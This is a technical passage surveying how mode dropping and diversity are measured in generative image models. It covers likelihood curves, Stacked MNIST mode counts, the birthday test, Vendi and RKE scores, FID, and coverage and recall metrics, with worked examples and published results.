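A comparison on CIFAR-10 covered several kinds of GAN, with hidden vectors of 2, 10 or 100 numbers. The kind of GAN made almost no difference to the curve, but longer hidden vectors gave closer reproductions. A low likelihood can therefore come from a hidden vector too short to specify an image's details, even if the generator has dropped no modes.

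They also damaged a working VAE in two ways. First, they drew most hidden vectors from a much wider distribution, so that most samples were garbage, as in a version of the mixture that Theis and colleagues described. The error barely changed at high rates but rose sharply at low rates, so the curve showed a fault that the likelihood had not. Second, they blurred the VAE's output. The error rose at high rates, as it should, but fell at low rates, because a blurred image is closer on average to a randomly chosen digit than a sharp one is. The low-rate end of the curve thus has the same weakness that lets k-means score better than real digits.

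The rate at a fixed distortion is the useful measure for mode dropping. If a generator produces a kind of image correctly but ten times too rarely, the rate for those images rises by about 2.3 nats. If it cannot produce that kind at all, the distortion stays high however large the rate becomes. As with likelihood, seeing these effects requires a separate curve for each class or style.

### Larger GANs

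Annealed importance sampling can also score much larger generators. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, applied it to networks such as BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL, which produce realistic photographs. To reduce computation, they used 4 chains of 500 steps, whereas the MNIST study used 16 chains of 10,000. In trials with longer chains, the scores of most images had settled by 500 steps. A settled score can still be too low if every chain has missed the best hidden vectors.

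They set $\sigma^2$ to each GAN's average squared error in reproducing its training images. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL scored 7.27 bits per pixel value, a version of BigGAN 6.68, and a diffusion model 2.99, where lower is better. StyleGAN-XL had the best FID, at 1.88, compared with 2.92 for the diffusion model and 8.7 for BigGAN. The diffusion model did not have to use one fixed noise level for all pixels, so part of its lead in likelihood comes from the noise model. The two GANs used the same kind of noise, and StyleGAN-XL's log-likelihood was about 1,250 nats per image lower than BigGAN's despite its much better FID.

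Friedman and Weiss conclude that these GANs misrepresent almost all parts of the data rather than just leaving some out. Their reconstructions support the claim that the misrepresentation is widespread. When they searched for latent vectors that would reproduce training images, the errors were typically ten times those for images the GAN had generated itself, and the results were often realistic pictures of a different bird. Their case against mode collapse is weaker, because it relies on good FIDs, and FID does not measure coverage separately from image quality.

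The likelihood estimates also varied with image content, as they do for flows and diffusion models. A StyleGAN-XL trained only on photographs of herons gave higher likelihoods to house numbers and plain blocks of colour than to unseen photographs of herons. Among the heron photographs, it gave higher likelihoods to those with large flat areas.

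## Counting modes and near-duplicates in samples

A generator with no density can still produce as many samples as anyone wants, so a simple check for missing modes is to draw some and count the different things among them. If the generator gives a mode probability $w$, that mode is absent from $n$ independent samples with probability

$$(1-w)^n \approx e^{-nw}.$$

For a mode with probability $w = 0.001$, the chance of missing it falls to 5% at about 3,000 samples. In general, a 95% chance of seeing a given mode takes about $3/w$ samples. Seeing every mode takes more: if there are 1,000 equally common modes, 3,000 samples from a perfect generator would still miss about 50 of them, and a 95% chance of seeing them all takes about 9,900 samples.

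By the same formula, if a mode never appears in $n$ samples, we can be 95% confident only that its probability under the generator is below about $3/n$. For example, if a mode makes up 0.1% of the data but is missing from 26,000 samples, we can conclude at that confidence that the generator produces it at less than an eighth of the correct rate, but it may still produce it occasionally.

### Data with known modes

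Modes are easiest to count on artificial data, and one common test uses a mixture of small Gaussians in the plane, often arranged in a grid. Zhong and colleagues counted a mode as covered if, among $N$ samples and $M$ modes, at least $0.01\,N/M$ samples landed within three standard deviations of its centre. In two dimensions, that region contains 99% of a Gaussian. With 25 modes and 2,500 samples, a fair share is 100 samples per mode, but the rule requires only one. It can therefore count a mode as covered when the generator produces it a hundredth as often as it should, and it would also count a mode whose samples all sit on one point.

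Stacked MNIST is the usual test with images. Each image has a random MNIST digit in each of its three colour channels, giving 1,000 equally likely combinations. A digit classifier labels each channel separately, and the three labels together identify the mode. *VEEGAN* and *PacGAN* (2017), another GAN training method, both used 26,000 samples. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) used 10,000, which is just about enough, since a perfect generator would miss at least one mode in only 4% of sets of that size.

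The usual count does not measure how often each mode appears. *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) states that a mode counts if at least one sample falls in it. A generator that made half of the 1,000 combinations ten times as often as the other half would still reach about 996 of them in 26,000 samples. For this reason, papers usually also report the reverse KL divergence between the mode frequencies of the samples and those of the data, which would be about 0.39 nats for this generator. Even a perfect generator would average about 0.02 nats with 26,000 samples and about 0.05 with 10,000, because random variation makes the frequencies slightly uneven. Results from different sample sizes are therefore not quite comparable.

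Even a full count with a perfect KL divergence can miss a lot. A program that stores one picture of each digit and stacks three at random would produce all 1,000 combinations in the right proportions, using only ten digit images. The classifier can also hide a missing mode. If it misreads 1% of digits, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine labels, a combination that the generator never makes has a 54% chance of being counted at least once in 26,000 samples. And because all 1,000 modes are equally common, the test reveals little about rare ones. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* shows that a GAN can lose modes even when there are only ten, if the data are imbalanced.

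### Comparing proportions in bins

Photographs come with no list of modes, but one can divide them into groups and compare proportions. Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, ran k-means clustering on the training images to get $K$ clusters, which serve as bins. Each generated image then goes into the bin with the nearest centre. If a share $P_p$ of the $N_p$ training images and a share $P_q$ of the $N_q$ generated images fall in a bin, the test statistic is

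$$z = \frac{P_p - P_q}{\sqrt{P(1-P)\left(\frac1{N_p}+\frac1{N_q}\right)}},$$

where $P$ is the share in the two sets combined. The bin counts as different if a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The final score is the fraction of bins that differ, so a perfect generator should score about 0.05.

They drew 20,000 samples from each of several models trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The table gives some of the results. They fitted the Gaussian mixture by maximum likelihood, and the last four GANs differ in their losses or network design.

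| Source of the images | 100 bins | 300 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Unseen real images | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DCGAN | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| WGAN | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| VAE | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BEGAN | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The Gaussian mixture made blurrier faces than the GANs but came much closer to the right proportions of each kind of face. It may have had an advantage because its own training started from k-means clusters. With other starting points, its scores were slightly worse but still better than those of most of the GANs.

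A score of 0.94 means that BEGAN's share of samples differed significantly from the training data's in 94% of the bins, not that it dropped 94% of the modes. With 200,000 training images and 20,000 samples, a bin that holds 1% of the data counts as different once the generator's share falls outside roughly 0.85% to 1.15%. Most of the differing bins could be only mildly underweighted or overweighted, and with enough samples almost any imperfect model would fail in nearly every bin. Finding dropped modes requires looking at the bins themselves. Richardson and Weiss did this for BEGAN and found some bins that it had left almost empty. The bins reflected features such as hats, sunglasses and pose, as well as colour.

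The method sorts images into bins by their raw pixels, so it doesn't rely on a network trained for another task. But if a model's faces are all slightly too pale, they could land in the wrong bins even if no kind of face is missing. This might explain part of the VAE's poor score. The method also works on other data that can be sensibly clustered. *Audio representations for deep learning in sound synthesis* (2022) reports that the music generator GANSynth was tested with 50 bins of spectrograms. A mode smaller than a bin can disappear unnoticed if the model produces enough extra samples from the rest of that bin.

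### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang's near-duplicate test is based on the birthday paradox: in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. The test does not require dividing the images into modes.

Suppose a generator makes $N$ different images, all equally often. A sample of $s$ images contains $s(s-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/N$. The chance of finding no duplicates is therefore about

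$$e^{-s^2/2N}.$$

This equals one half when $N = s^2/(2\log 2) \approx 0.72\,s^2$. So if about half of all samples of size $s$ contain a duplicate, the generator's support, the set of images it can make, contains roughly $s^2$ images. Arora and Zhang ignore the factor of 0.72, which has a small effect compared with the other uncertainties.

Because a GAN's output varies continuously, two samples are almost never identical in every pixel. Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates instead:

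1. Draw $s$ images from the generator.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any would pass as duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples to find out how often duplicates occur.

A sample of 400 images has 79,800 pairs, far too many to check by eye, so a program picks out likely duplicates for people to check. The program doesn't need to be very good at judging similarity, since people make the final decision, but if it misses some duplicates, the estimate of the support's size will be too high.

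When a DCGAN trained on CelebA generated samples of about 400 faces, at least half of the samples contained a duplicate. This suggests a support of about 160,000 faces, fewer than the number of training photographs. With 640 faces, 90% of the samples contained a duplicate, fairly close to the 83% that the formula predicts. For ALI, another type of GAN, the samples had to contain 1,000 faces before at least half of them had a duplicate, which suggests a support of about a million faces.

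On CIFAR-10, Arora and Zhang tested a GAN that generates images of a chosen class. For cars and frogs, a batch of 50 samples contained a duplicate half the time, which implies about 2,500 different images of each. Aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed a batch of 500, which implies about 250,000 of each. The training images nearest to the duplicates looked quite different from them, so the GAN had not simply memorised its data.

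The obvious objection is that images need not be equally probable. Arora and Zhang raise it themselves: if a generator produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise chooses from an enormous number of others, a sample of 20 will probably contain a duplicate. (The chance is 61%.) The test would then suggest a support of a few hundred. Their reply is that such unevenness would itself be a failure of training. That is a good defence of the test as a way to find faults, but it means that duplicates don't put an upper limit on the number of images a generator can make. What the test estimates is

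$$\beta = \frac{1}{\sum_x p(x)^2},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ and the sum is the chance that two draws match. For $N$ equally likely images $\beta$ is $N$, but for the uneven generator it is about 100.

In samples from a DCGAN trained on photographs of bedrooms, the closest pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which made up 43 of 900 samples. When Arora and Zhang ignored these images, even the most similar pairs did not look alike. They could not get a clear result for VAEs either, because the faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same.

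The birthday test is better at detecting within-mode collapse than dropped modes. A generator that made only women's faces, in endless variety, would pass easily. A program that replays a training set of 200,000 photographs would do worse, even though it covers every mode, because half of its samples of about 530 images would contain a duplicate. Richardson and Weiss also note that such tests catch severe collapse but don't compare the samples with the data.

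### Scores that need no real data

The birthday test uses only near-identical pairs. Other scores use degrees of similarity, given by a function $k(x,x')$ that is 1 for identical samples and 0 for samples with nothing in common. The simplest averages over all pairs. In chemistry, the resulting score is known as internal diversity:

$$\text{IntDiv} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j).$$

If the samples fall into $m$ equal groups, identical within a group and completely different between groups, this measure equals $1 - 1/m$. Dropping half of 1,000 modes lowers it only from 0.999 to 0.998.

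The average also hides duplicates. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) compared 2,500 molecules from each of eight generators. A hidden Markov model had the third-highest internal diversity, although it produced many clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. If 2,500 molecules came in 250 sets of ten copies, only 0.4% of all pairs would be identical, too few to change the average much.

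Ecologists have a measure, the *effective number* of species, that does grow in proportion to the number of kinds. It is the exponential of the entropy of the species' proportions, which equals $m$ for $m$ equally common species and less if some are rare.

The **Inception Score** does much the same with the labels that a classifier gives to images, usually one trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each generated image $x$, the classifier outputs a probability $p(y\mid x)$ for every class $y$. Let $p(y)$ be the average of these outputs over all the samples. The score is

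$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

When the classifier is certain about every image, the Inception Score equals the effective number of classes in the sample. Uncertainty lowers the score, so it mixes image quality with variety. One perfect picture per class is enough for the maximum score, even if there is no other variety within classes. The score is also higher when images are spread evenly across classes, even if the real data are not. If 90% of the data are cats and 10% are dogs, a faithful generator scores 1.38 at best, while one that makes equal numbers of each can score 2. The score is of little use for data that don't match the classifier's labels. In tests by Friedman and Dieng, three good generators of bedroom images scored between 2.4 and 2.6.

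The **Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, needs a similarity function instead of labels. Put the similarities between all $n$ samples in a matrix $K$, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. For a suitable similarity function they are never negative, and they add up to 1, so one can treat them like the proportions of species:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

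Jalali, Li and Farnia, in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation of Generative Models in Learning Multi-modal Distributions*, proposed a close relative, the Rényi kernel entropy (RKE), because it was unclear how existing scores related to the number of modes. In its exponential form, it is

$$\text{RKE} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j)^2}.$$

*Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) points out that RKE takes much less computation for large samples because the second expression needs no eigenvalues. With unlimited samples, RKE becomes $1/\mathbb{E}[k^2(x,x')]$, which *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024) describes as an estimate of the number of modes. If $k$ is 1 for identical images and 0 for all others, this limit equals the quantity $\beta$ that the birthday test estimates.

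For a small example, take three images, two of them alike and the third unrelated:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $K/3$ are 0.6, 0.067 and 0.333. The Vendi score is $\exp(0.306 + 0.181 + 0.366) \approx 2.35$, and RKE is $9/4.28 \approx 2.10$. Both fall between 2 and 3, as they should for two clearly different images and a third that adds a little variety. If the first two images were identical, the scores would be 1.89 and 1.80. Both are below 2 because one kind of image would be twice as common as the other.

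Neither the Vendi score nor RKE is sensitive to rare modes. Suppose a dataset has ten common modes with 9.9% of the data each and ten rare ones with 0.1% each, all completely dissimilar. A generator that drops the ten rare modes loses half of the modes, but its Vendi score is 10, compared with 10.6 for the data. For RKE, the values are 10 and 10.2.

The Vendi score can distinguish generators that both produce every mode of Stacked MNIST. Friedman and Dieng compared the prescribed GAN of Dieng and colleagues with a self-conditioned GAN, using a classifier's output to measure similarity between samples. The table also gives the effective number of modes, calculated from the mode proportions alone.

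| Source | Modes found | Effective number of modes | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 1,000 | 950.8 | 943.7 |
| Prescribed GAN | 1,000 | 948.7 | 866.6 |
| Self-conditioned GAN | 1,000 | 921.0 | 746.7 |

Drawing 10,000 samples from 1,000 equal modes would give an effective number of only about 951, so the real data's value probably falls below 1,000 only because of sampling noise. The prescribed GAN's value is close to that of the real data, so its modes are almost evenly balanced. Its Vendi score is clearly lower than the data's, and uneven proportions cannot fully explain that gap. Part of it could come from digits that are hard to classify, since the similarities are computed from a classifier's probabilities.

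How well a Vendi score detects mode dropping depends on its similarity function. To simulate mode dropping, Friedman and Dieng took 500 MNIST digits from the first class only, then from the first two, and so on up to ten, and compared them pixel by pixel. The score rose steadily for the first six classes and then fluctuated. With this similarity function, the score would not reliably reveal the loss of one or two digit classes.

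In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures on artificial mixtures of Gaussians and on sentences from Wikipedia. They separately varied the number of categories, how evenly items were spread over them, and the distance between categories. Vendi and RKE tracked these changes better than average pairwise distance, but no measure responded to just one of the three. A drop in a diversity score could therefore mean that modes are missing, unbalanced or closer together. Sentences may behave differently from images, but the Gaussian results suggest that the problem is general.

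### When invented variety hides a missing mode

None of these scores involves the real data, so they cannot distinguish variety that belongs there from variety that does not. Suppose the data consist of ten equally common digits, and $k$ is 1 within a digit class and 0 otherwise. The Vendi score of the data is 10. Now take a generator that never makes a 2 and spends that tenth of its output on ten kinds of meaningless scribble, each unlike anything else. Its Vendi score is

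$$\exp(0.9\log 10 + 0.1\log 100) \approx 12.6.$$

A model that has dropped a mode can still appear more diverse than the data when measured by the Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng warn that even random noise can score highly, and recommend using Vendi together with a measure of quality.

Their own results include less extreme examples. Seven of the eight molecule generators had higher Vendi scores than the real molecules, which scored 404; the highest score was 537. Among three generators of cat photographs, the one with the highest Vendi score also had the worst FID and the smallest share of realistic images. The Vendi score cannot show whether that generator's extra variety was real or invented, which requires comparing the samples with real neighbours.

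### Diversity bias in recent image generators

A diversity score becomes more informative when one also computes it for real images, with the same number of samples and the same similarity function. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, did this for a range of well-known generators. They compared images in the feature space of DINOv2, a network trained on a large and varied set of images. The results for ImageNet were:

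| Source | Type | Vendi | RKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | – | 2,534 | 36.8 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 2,280 | 29.7 |
| RQ-Transformer | Autoregressive | 2,214 | 29.2 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2,210 | 31.3 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 2,174 | 30.6 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 2,155 | 34.1 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 1,655 | 26.9 |

Every model scored below the real images on both measures. The best model reached 90% of the real images' Vendi score, and BigGAN reached 65%. The gap was larger on the FFHQ faces, where the real photographs scored 513 and the best model scored 344. With three other feature spaces, the real images always scored at least as high as the generated ones.

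The two scores rank the models' diversity differently. LDM has the highest RKE of the six models but the second-lowest Vendi score. Neither score is a literal count of modes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, yet its RKE is only 37, because even unrelated images have some similarity in this feature space. An RKE of 37 corresponds to a typical similarity of about 0.16 between two random images.

Farnia and colleagues suggest that the shortfall begins with the training set, because any finite sample tends to look less diverse than its source. For $r$ equally likely outcomes and a large sample of size $n$, the measured entropy is too low by about $(r-1)/2n$ nats on average. For the same reason, a perfect generator does not get a KL divergence of zero on Stacked MNIST. They proved a similar result for the Vendi score, whose expected logarithm never falls as the sample grows. Leaving out each of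 $n+1$ samples in turn gives $n+1$ normalised similarity matrices, and when these are written in feature space, their average is the matrix for the full sample. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of this average is at least as high as the average of the separate entropies. In their measurements, the Vendi scores of real images were still rising at 20,000 images, about the largest sample for which the calculation is practical.

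If a training set is less diverse than the world it came from, a model that imitates it closely may be too. Farnia and colleagues tested this by training on subsets. StyleGAN-XL had a Vendi score of 2,203 when trained on all of ImageNet, 1,432 when trained on half, and 255 when trained on a tenth. For a latent diffusion model trained on FFHQ, the score fell from 295 with the full set to 261 with half and 170 with a quarter.

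These experiments are good evidence that models trained on less data produce less varied images, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. A program that replayed a training set of a million images at random would repeat an earlier image in only about 200 of 20,000 draws, so it would score almost as high as 20,000 new photographs. Even with 100,000 training images, about 18,000 of the draws would be distinct. The limited diversity of the training set can therefore explain only a small part of the gap on ImageNet, and very little of StyleGAN-XL's fall to 255. Farnia and colleagues observe that the model did not reproduce its smaller training sets well enough to recover their diversity. Most of the loss must arise during training or during sampling, for instance from sampling settings that favour quality over variety.

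Changing how a model samples can recover some of the missing variety. Farnia and colleagues modified the sampling of DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model, to steer each new image away from earlier ones. This raised its Vendi score from 604 to 751, compared with 1,748 for real images in the same test. The Fréchet distance to the real images, calculated like FID but with DINOv2 features, fell from 422 to 320. Variety absent from the data would probably have increased that distance, so at least part of the gain seems to be variety found in the data.

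## Measuring how much of the real data the samples cover

Many scores compare generated samples directly with real examples, usually in a feature space, but they differ in what counts as covering a real example. Some fall as soon as a mode becomes rare, while others fall only when it disappears. One widely used score can rise when there are fewer samples.

### One distance for two faults

The best-known comparison is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It treats the real and the generated features, taken from a network trained on ImageNet, as two Gaussian distributions, with means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, and takes the Fréchet distance between them:

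$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If half the data sit at −1 and half at 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
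| Makes only 1s | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes both values equally often, but 1.41 too high | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |
| Draws from a bell curve centred at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The distance is the same for the first generator, which has dropped a mode, and the second, which has kept both modes but never produces a correct value. The third gets a perfect score, although almost none of its samples land on either data value.

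Real FIDs use many features, so such exact coincidences are unlikely, but the ambiguity remains. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) cites a case that Sajjadi and colleagues reported in 2018, in which two generators had similar FIDs but differed visibly in realism and variety. FID generally agrees with human judgements of image quality, so it is useful for ranking models, but it does not show why a model ranks low.

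### Precision–recall curves

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed to measure the two faults separately. Precision is the share of the samples that the data distribution could have produced, and recall is the share of the data that the generator could have produced. Their method gives a curve of possible pairs. Write $p$ for the data distribution and $g$ for the generator's. The generator reaches precision $a$ at recall $b$ if some distribution $\mu$ makes up a share $a$ of its samples and a share $b$ of the data:

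$$g = a\,\mu + (1-a)\,\nu_g, \qquad p = b\,\mu + (1-b)\,\nu_p,$$

where $\nu_g$ and $\nu_p$ are whatever is left over.

The precision–recall curve distinguishes the two generators that had the same Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.036. The one that produces nine of the ten modes perfectly reaches precision 1 at recall 0.9. The other produces all ten modes, but a tenth of its samples are bad images, so it reaches precision 0.9 at recall 1.

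The curve also shows underweighting. Suppose a generator produces one of ten modes at a tenth of the correct rate and the others at 1.1 times the correct rate. To reach recall 1, $\mu$ must equal the data distribution, and the rare mode then limits precision to 0.1. At precision 1, recall is about 0.91. The highest recall on the curve is 1, the same as for a perfect generator, so reporting only that value would miss the underweighting.

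For images, Sajjadi and colleagues grouped the features into clusters with k-means and compared the shares of real and generated images that fell in each cluster. Naeem and colleagues object that the clusters depend on where k-means starts, and that the method produces infinitely many numbers when people usually want one or two.

### Five ways to cover a real example

Later scores use balls instead of clusters. Each ball is centred on one example in a set and just reaches that example's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set, so the balls are smaller where examples are closer together.

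**Improved recall**, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced in 2019, puts the balls around generated examples. It is the share of real examples that lie inside at least one ball. Its weakness is that a single sample far from all the others gets a very large ball, which may contain many real examples unlike anything the generator produces.

**The Coverage score** of Naeem and colleagues instead uses balls around real examples, and measures the share of them that contain at least one generated example. A strange sample can no longer inflate the score, and the balls only have to be computed once per dataset.

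The Coverage score also has a known expected value for a perfect generator. If the sets of real and generated examples are equally large, each near neighbour of a real example is equally likely to come from either set. The ball around a real example contains no generated examples only if its $k$ nearest neighbours are all real, which has probability of about $2^{-k}$. The expected score is therefore about $1-2^{-k}$, or 0.969 for the usual $k=5$, whatever the data distribution.

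The same argument shows how weakly the score responds to underweighting. If a generator makes some kind of example at $r$ times the correct rate, the share of those real examples that it covers is about

$$1-\frac{1}{(1+r)^k}.$$

For $k=5$, this is 87% when the generator makes them at half the correct rate, and still 38% at a tenth of the correct rate.

**β-recall** comes from *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* and leaves out the generator's outliers. In theory, it is the share $R_\beta$ of real examples inside the smallest region that holds a share $\beta$ of the generator's output. In practice, a network first squeezes the real data into a single sphere. The method then keeps the share $\beta$ of generated examples closest to their own centre, and counts a real example as covered if one of these lies in its ball. When $\beta=1$, this is the Coverage score in a different feature space.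 The published single number, integrated β-recall, combines all values of $\beta$:

$$1-2\int_0^1 |R_\beta-\beta|\,d\beta.$$

**Clipped Coverage**, from Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, also uses balls around real examples, but it counts how many generated examples each one holds. If the ball of real example $i$ holds $c_i$ of them, the uncalibrated score is

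$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \min\left(\frac{c_i}{k},\,1\right).$$

The limit of 1 stops a crowded region from making up for an empty one.

A perfect generator scores below 1 on this formula, because by chance some balls hold fewer than $k$ generated examples. Salvy and colleagues therefore calculated the expected value when a share $s$ of the samples follows the data distribution and the rest fall outside every ball. This value depends only on the order of the neighbours, so it is the same for all continuous data. For large samples and $k=5$, it is about 0.75 when $s=1$ and 0.47 when $s=0.5$. The calibrated score is the $s$ whose expected value matches the observed one, so 0.47 becomes 0.5. A generator that drops one of ten equal modes and matches the other nine gets 0.9.

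**Capacity-aware coverage**, from *CADMA*, pairs each real example with at most one generated example that lies in its ball, and uses each generated example at most once. The score is the largest possible number of pairs divided by the number of real examples. The two sets must be the same size. The balls are larger than in the other scores, usually with $k=70$, but none may exceed the average radius, which limits the effect of outliers among the real examples.

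| Score | Balls around | A real example counts as covered if |
|---|---|---|
| Improved recall | Generated examples | It lies in any ball |
| Coverage score | Real examples | Its ball holds a generated example |
| β-recall | Real examples | Its ball holds one of the more typical generated examples |
| Clipped Coverage | Real examples | Its ball holds $k$ generated examples, with part credit for fewer |
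| Capacity-aware coverage | Real examples | It has a generated partner in its ball |

*CADMA* adds two diagnostic scores. Its dropping score is the Coverage score, computed with the same balls, minus capacity-aware coverage. It measures how many real examples have generated neighbours but no partner. Its collapse score is the share of generated examples in at least one ball, minus capacity-aware coverage. It measures surplus samples in regions that the data occupy.

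### A worked example

Suppose two clusters are far apart, each has three real examples, and $k=2$. The ball around each real example extends to the farther of the other two real examples in its cluster. A generator makes five examples in the first cluster and one in the second, and each generated example lies inside all three balls of its cluster.

| Score | First cluster | Second cluster | Result |
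|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage score | 3 balls occupied | 3 balls occupied | 6/6 = 1 |
| Clipped Coverage, uncalibrated | 1 for each example | 1/2 for each example | 4.5/6 = 0.75 |
| Capacity-aware coverage | 3 pairs | 1 pair | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |

The Coverage score is perfect because the only sample in the second cluster lies inside three balls. The dropping score is $6/6-4/6=2/6$ because two real examples in the second cluster are unmatched. The collapse score is also $6/6-4/6=2/6$ because the first cluster has two surplus samples.

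Capacity-aware coverage equals the overlap between the two sets of proportions, $\min(1/2,\,5/6)+\min(1/2,\,1/6)=4/6$. The calibration of Clipped Coverage does not work with so few examples. With six real and six generated examples, a perfect generator would average only about 0.70 on the uncalibrated formula, so an uncalibrated score of 0.75 would become a calibrated score of 1.

Improved recall also counts the second cluster as fully covered, but for a different reason. The lone sample's two nearest generated neighbours are both in the first cluster, so its ball stretches across the gap and contains the three real examples around it.

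Now suppose the generator drops the second cluster and makes all six of its examples in the first. The Coverage score and capacity-aware coverage both fall to 3/6, and improved recall falls to 3/6 or lower. The collapse score rises to 3/6. But the dropping score falls to zero, because no real example in the second cluster has a generated neighbour any more. The dropping score therefore has to be read together with capacity-aware coverage, since a score of zero doesn't rule out a dropped mode.

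### Removing modes on purpose

Researchers test these scores by removing modes from a set of samples and checking whether the score falls. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* reports a test that gradually removes every digit except zero. Standard recall did not change until the other nine digits were completely gone. Integrated β-recall fell steadily, while the matching measure of realism correctly stayed the same.

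In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of realism and diversity scores more broadly. Two of the three had helped devise β-recall, one of the scores they criticised. One test removed up to nine of ten Gaussian modes, one at a time, and another reduced the weights of those nine together. Each test used 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and a score had to behave correctly in all three.

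To pass, a score had to fall by at least 0.2 overall. When modes were removed one at a time, it also had to fall by at least 0.1 by the halfway point. When they were removed together, it had to fall by at least 0.1 by the time the weights had shrunk by 95%. A separate criterion required the score to be within 0.05 of 1 before any modes were removed. The last row of the table comes from Salvy and colleagues, who ran the same code on their own score.

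| Score | One at a time | All together | Close to 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved recall | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Coverage score | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated β-recall | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Recall cover | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Symmetric recall | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Probabilistic recall | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Clipped Coverage | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Three of these are variants of the earlier scores. Recall cover requires a real example's ball to contain several generated examples instead of one. Symmetric recall is the smaller of improved recall and the Coverage score. Probabilistic recall gives all generated examples balls of the same size and gives a real example less weight the farther it lies from their centres.

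The Coverage score does well here, but the second test is lenient, because a score can pass it while barely changing until the nine modes are almost gone. When the generator produces nine of the ten modes at half their correct rates, the formula given earlier puts the Coverage score at about 0.88, down from 0.97, even though the overlap between the generator's proportions and those of the data is only 0.55.

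*CADMA* used that overlap as the correct answer and measured how far each score strayed from it. Two of its four tests moved samples from all the other modes into a single one, using seven Gaussian modes or the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The other two replaced good samples with outliers. Average errors over the four tests were:

| Score | Average error |
|---|---|
| Integrated β-recall | 0.355 |
| Improved recall | 0.213 |
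| Coverage score | 0.209 |
| Probabilistic recall | 0.174 |
| Recall cover | 0.093 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.035 |
| Capacity-aware coverage | 0.027 |

Whether an error of 0.213 is a fault depends on what recall is meant to measure. Improved recall estimates the share of real data lying where the model *can* generate, which should stay at 1 until a mode vanishes, so a flat line is correct. *CADMA* graded it as a measure of overlap, which should fall in proportion to the thinning. The tests do show that neither improved recall nor the Coverage score is reliable for detecting underweighting. They show less about complete dropping, because *CADMA* thinned all the affected modes together and never removed a single mode while leaving the others intact.

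### How recall can rise as samples disappear

In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) compared 500 real brain MRI slices, each from a different patient, with 500 slices from a diffusion model. They then deleted generated slices in random order until a fifth were left.

| Generated slices removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage score | 0.384 | 0.360 | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.152 |

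Over the same range, improved recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308. These figures use features from the fourth of the network's twelve layers, but recall tended to rise in all twelve.

This happens because the balls grow. Improved recall sets each ball's radius by the distance to other generated examples, which are farther apart when there are fewer of them. With a fifth as many points, a ball needs about five times the volume to include the same number of neighbours.

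A one-dimensional example shows how deleting generated points can increase measured coverage. If the generated points are at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and $k=1$, every radius is 1, so the balls extend only to 11 and miss a real point at 11.5. Deleting the odd-numbered points leaves the rest 2 apart, which doubles every radius. The ball around 10 then reaches 12, and the real point counts as covered even though the generated point nearest to it has not moved. Most of the real scans initially lay outside every ball, so many could become covered as the balls grew.

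Deleting generated examples cannot raise the Coverage score. The radii of its balls depend only on the real data, so a deletion can leave a ball without any generated examples but cannot enlarge it.

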